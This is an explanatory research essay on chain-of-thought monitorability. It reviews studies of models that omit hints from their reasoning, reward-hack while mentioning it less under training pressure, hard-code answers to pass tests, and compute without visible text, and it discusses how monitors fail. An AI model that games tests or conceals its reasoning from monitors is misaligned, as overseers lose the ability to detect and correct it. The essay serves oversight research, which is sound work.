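Researchers don't appear to have analyzed models trained on swapped traces in this way. The closest work, *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), used probes and causal tests on small transformers trained with and without CoT on tasks such as sorting. The small maze model would be a good subject. If its hidden states at the trace positions contained cells of the correct path, and transplanting those states into another maze's run changed the plan, the model would be using the irrelevant trace as a place to compute. If the path appeared in the hidden states only as the model wrote the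 plan, the benefit would more likely come from what the model learned from the traces in training.

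## What reading the visible tokens can reveal

Most people who rely on a model's answers can't inspect its hidden states. They see only its text, and often only a summary of its CoT, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the raw CoT of their production models. How much readers can learn from a trace depends on what they want to know.

### Valid, faithful or informative

A trace can have any of three properties, and each needs its own test.

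- **Validity:** The trace is a correct derivation, which a program can check for mazes and artificial word problems.
- **Faithfulness:** The trace matches the computation that produced the answer. The text alone can't settle this, so researchers change the prompt, the trace or the hidden states and see whether the answer changes as the text would lead them to expect.
- **Monitorability:** The trace helps an observer predict something relevant about the model's behaviour, such as whether its code cheats on a test. UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), a primer from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines the term more broadly, to cover whatever we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence.

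Suppose a company asks a model for a function that squares any number, and the model's context includes the tests, which use only 2, 3 and 5. The model writes that a function that is right for three inputs is right for all of them, so it will return just 4, 9 and 25. This argument is invalid. Suppose also that the model's hidden states had fixed this shortcut before it wrote anything, and that the argument played no part in the choice. Then the trace is also unfaithful. But anyone who reads it can still predict that the code will pass the tests and fail on 6.

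The abstract tokens of Ramji and colleagues seem to be part of the computation, since shuffling them lowers accuracy, but a person can't predict anything from them. A trace can also reveal some properties of an answer but not others. In Bürger and colleagues' medical cases, a reader could see which diagnosis the model was heading for but not that the patient's sex had influenced it.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make the requirement for monitoring precise with mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a given prompt, it is

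I(CoT; output) = H(output) − H(output, given the CoT),

where H is uncertainty in bits. If an observer who sees only the task thinks cheating is as likely as not, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the CoT always leaves the observer 90% sure one way or the other, and rightly so, about 0.47 bits remain, and the CoT has supplied the other 0.53.

Anwar and colleagues show that a monitor can work only if the mutual information is above zero, but that this isn't enough. The monitor must also be able to extract the information and then draw the right conclusion from it. They call any shortfall in extraction the information gap.

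This explains why the kinds of corrupted text in the earlier experiments differ so much in how useful they are to an overseer. A fixed row of dots is the same whatever the model is about to answer, so its mutual information with the output is zero, and no monitor can learn anything from the dots, however much the model computed at those positions. A scrambled block of text that carries real intermediate results may contain plenty of information but have a wide information gap. An invalid trace that still leads to the stated answer may have almost no gap.

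### The case against reading traces as thought

Traces often make sense, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that this may be an accident. Models learn from human text, so they reproduce human habits such as writing "hmm" and "aha", and the usual reinforcement learning rewards the final answer without checking the steps. This training doesn't ensure that the steps are true, and more training of this kind could make them less readable.

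Much of their evidence comes from the maze and question-answering experiments, in which invalid traces accompany correct answers. They also draw on two studies of human readers. In one, people who could not check a model's answer themselves saw it alone, with the model's reasoning, or with a summary of that reasoning. Both the reasoning and the summaries made people trust the answer more, whether it was right or wrong, so they accepted more wrong answers.

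The other study compared traces that help people with traces that help models in training. Training on DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering traces produced the most accurate models, but people rated those traces lowest for interpretability and predictability. DeepSeek faced a similar trade-off when it built R1. An earlier version mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and according to Kambhampati and colleagues, retraining on curated English traces lowered accuracy without any measured improvement in validity.

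They therefore recommend checking the solution rather than the trace, and say developers can optimise intermediate tokens for accuracy alone, even if the tokens no longer look like language. They exempt tool calls because a command that runs a program has a meaning outside the model.

This case is strong for someone deciding whether to believe an answer, because that reader needs valid reasoning and a fluent trace is persuasive even when its reasoning is invalid. A safety team reads the trace to find out whether a model is planning to cheat, and an argument for cheating is just as useful a warning if it is invalid. Checking the solution doesn't replace reading the trace, since code written to fool a set of tests passes them.

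They also go too far in arguing that "aha" can't mark a change in a model's internal state because the model has no such state and the next forward pass differs only by one added token. Attention lets the model draw on all its earlier hidden states. A better reason not to take such words at face value is that they didn't reliably coincide with a shift in Boppana and colleagues' probe readings.

### Why hard tasks leave more in the text

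Korbak and colleagues argue for monitoring on the grounds that models can't work through a long series of dependent steps without writing tokens. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, are likely to need long planning, so a model that attempted one would have to write much of the plan in its chain of thought, where a monitor could find it. They also expect models to tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though this gives weaker assurance.

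"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" warns that we may lose the ability to monitor models by reading their chain of thought (CoT). Training that rewards a CoT for looking good could stop the text from reflecting the model's computation, heavy reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from ordinary language, and new architectures could reason without text.

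The best-known evidence against relying on CoT comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the model switched its answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its CoT mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The CoTs that left the hint out were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

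They also trained a model in settings where it could earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, reply that these tests made the bad behaviour too easy. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, they distinguish CoT that rationalises an answer from CoT that computes it. Copying a letter from a hint takes no reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write about it. When they made the hints harder, so that using them took several steps of reasoning, those steps appeared in the text.

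Emmons and colleagues' argument is a good answer to the Anthropic result, but it covers only behaviour that the model can't manage without writing. It also doesn't imply that hard questions are safe to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks, and Chen, Benton and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones. Both findings are compatible with the argument, because it applies only when the behaviour being monitored is difficult, and using a hint is just as easy when the question is hard.

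Even if a model needs the text, only some of its computation has to pass through it. The rest may never appear there, as Bürger and colleagues' diagnoses show.

### Scoring a monitor

Catching misbehaviour is easy for a monitor that raises the alarm every time, so a useful score must also count false alarms. Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, use a measure called g-mean²:

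g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags a case that has the property, and the true negative rate is how often it clears a case that doesn't. The score is the product of the two rates. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that flags 80% of the cases with the property and clears 90% of those without it scores 0.72.

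They use three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor must tell whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
- In a process test, a problem has only a few possible routes to a solution, and the monitor must tell which one the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor must tell whether the final output has some property, such as a deliberate flaw.

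The process tests come closest to measuring faithfulness. The outcome-property tests require only a correlation between the text and the result, so a model could do well on them even if its reasoning did not affect its answer.

With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, Guan and colleagues found that most leading models of 2025 were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer CoTs were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which presents the same work, describes reading the CoT as potentially far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Guan and colleagues also found that a developer could make reasoning easier to monitor by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. It can match a larger model that reasons briefly, but the extra tokens take more computing power.

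In one set of tests, reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not materially reduce monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that monitorability improved with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, although training with longer contexts could reduce the gains and very hard training problems added almost nothing. Responses also became less varied as monitorability improved, which suggests that the models became more predictable because they settled on fewer ways of reasoning.

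The same study found that more monitorable models attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, but their answers often attended *less* to the reasoning. These are correlations, and attention is a poor measure of influence, but we would expect this pattern if a trace can become a better guide to an answer without having more influence on it.

### How much models can do without writing

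The argument from necessity weakens as models become able to do more before they write anything. Researchers measure this with a time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a person would need for it. They give a model tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its results, typically of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t)),

where t is the human time and a and b are fitted numbers. The horizon is the t at which the model succeeds half of the time, or 2^(a/b). For a no-CoT horizon, the model has to answer at once. A horizon of three minutes doesn't mean that the model spends three minutes on the task. It means that the model is as likely as not to solve, without written working, a problem that takes a person three minutes.

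In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems without chain of thought, and found that this horizon had been doubling about every nine months. He had Opus 4.5 estimate how long the problems take humans instead of timing people, so the trend is more trustworthy than the 3.5-minute estimate.

At that rate, the best models would have reached seven or eight minutes by September 2026. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), which extracts and discusses the system card, reports that the UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT horizon in mathematics at about 30 minutes. The commentary's prediction, based on Astra's general ability, had been 5 to 9 minutes. The institute had little time for testing, and it warned that the model may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate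 the estimate. The true figure could therefore be much lower, but even 8 minutes would be more than double Opus 4.5's figure from less than a year earlier.

Ordinary progress in pretraining partly drives the increase. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that no-CoT reasoning improves as a base model (one with pretraining only) gets better at predicting text, as measured by lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same relationship and argues that all leading companies should publish how their models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT horizons, as OpenAI has done.

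A plausible reason for the link is that much human writing leaves out the working. To predict the end of "17 × 24 = 408", a model has to find the product without writing down partial results, so learning to predict such text trains it to calculate without written steps. If that is right, developers can get more hidden reasoning without aiming for it. But larger models usually have both lower perplexity and more layers, so a correlation across models can't show how much of the gain comes from better prediction alone.

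Architecture also matters, and looped models allow a cleaner test. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times for each token, which sends results back to lower layers without writing them as tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes an open model that runs its middle layers three times and a research version with a variable number of passes. The research version's no-CoT horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a benchmark of serial reasoning, it kept improving up to ten passes, twice the number used in training.

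The weights stay the same and only the number of passes changes, so this is good causal evidence that greater depth lets a model do more reasoning without writing it out. The extra passes did not improve the model's recall of facts, which depends more on how many weights a model has. Its scores on tests of sabotage did not trend upwards either. This small model's CoT stayed legible but grew shorter, which left a monitor less text to read.

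The news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra uses a related design. Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). OpenAI attributes the fall in Astra's monitorability to a jump in capability, not to its architecture. This explanation fits its chief scientist's statement about the depth of its models, but outsiders can't check it.

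Filler tokens also let a model compute at positions where the visible text gives a reader no information. In one experiment, filler made a model more successful at meeting a simple secondary arithmetic condition.

OpenAI treats no-CoT ability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability because a model that can work without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. Astra did use fewer reasoning tokens than its predecessor in tests with no incentive to hide anything, and its CoT revealed less on average, although it still contained enough information for a monitor when Astra reasoned at sufficient length. The loss varied by test, and monitorability stayed almost perfect on some of them.

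### Text that a model can shape

Monitoring also depends on the reasoning text being hard for the model to adjust. OpenAI's other proxy, CoT controllability, measures this by asking models to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. If a model can't follow these instructions, its text is probably closely tied to the work it is doing.

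In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuring results from 13 models and more than 13,000 tasks. No leading model followed instructions about its chain of thought (CoT) more than 15.4% of the time. Models often noted in their CoT that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning. It also fell more than tenfold as OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

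Those results no longer describe the newest models. According to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9% among CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, whereas the March study had found a decrease. The kind of reinforcement learning may matter, since training only on mathematics problems gives a model no practice in following instructions about form. Training on text written by other models could teach a model what a CoT usually looks like, making that form easier to imitate on request.

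Capability doesn't fully explain the scores on this measure. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any model current in October 2026, which nobody had noticed because the benchmark didn't exist when Google released the model. Gemini models in general, including weaker ones, have more control than OpenAI's, so differences in training must account for part of the variation.

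Cheng quotes more direct evidence from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which examines a small experimental run in which the training process could see and reward the model's CoT. Over the run, signs of reward hacking, meaning solutions that exploit flaws in the scoring, became 26% more common in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the CoT rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

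In a comparable run where training had no access to the CoT, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. Pressure on the text is therefore the likely cause of the decline in the other run, although the comparison rests on a single small run of each kind. That decline is a clear example of the separation between behaviour and text that Korbak and colleagues warned about. The model hacked more often but mentioned it less, so someone reading only the CoT would have concluded that the model was improving.

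*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, some faster than the institute expected. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion from its two proxies and expects models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as the models become more capable. These trends concern what a model *could* leave out or reshape, and are less direct evidence of how often deployed models do so.

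### Looking beyond the text, and improving it

When the CoT leaves something out, other evidence can help. Monitors can read a model's tool calls and outputs along with its CoT, and OpenAI does this in production. Astra's actions alone gave a monitor more evidence than its predecessor's actions had. Actions are less useful for working out why a model did something, such as whether it gave a poor answer on purpose or because it didn't know a better one.

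Hidden states can supply some of the information missing from the text. Brauer and colleagues, for example, recovered intermediate values from DeepSeek V3's hidden states at filler positions. But they recovered only single numbers and names, and a plan spread over thousands of tokens would be much harder to recover. For now, hidden states are better used to supplement a readable CoT than to replace it.

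Developers could also train models to write more informative text. The obvious method, rewarding a model when a monitor approves of its CoT, risks teaching it to please the monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a CoT for being informative about the model's own output, whatever that output is. For a single CoT and output, the information is

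log p(output, given prompt and CoT) − log p(output, given prompt alone).

This measure is large when the chain of thought makes an otherwise surprising output predictable. It requires no monitor and no labels marking outputs as good or bad, so the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent.

The method improved monitorability in all three tested models whose CoTs had become less monitorable. One had been trained to shorten its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. In models with undamaged CoTs, probes and text-reading monitors both became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the CoT became more relevant to the final answer.

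A code that people can't read would earn as much reward as plain English, so the method could in principle raise mutual information without narrowing the information gap. The improvement in actual monitors is evidence that this didn't happen in the tested models, which had learned to write ordinary language long before this training. Longer training, or a model with Astra's control over its CoT, would be a harder test.

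A model could also earn much of the reward by stating its answer early and clearly. That would help an observer predict what the model will do, but not understand why. The objective doesn't reward valid steps, so a model trained this way could still give a bad argument for an answer that its reader correctly predicts.
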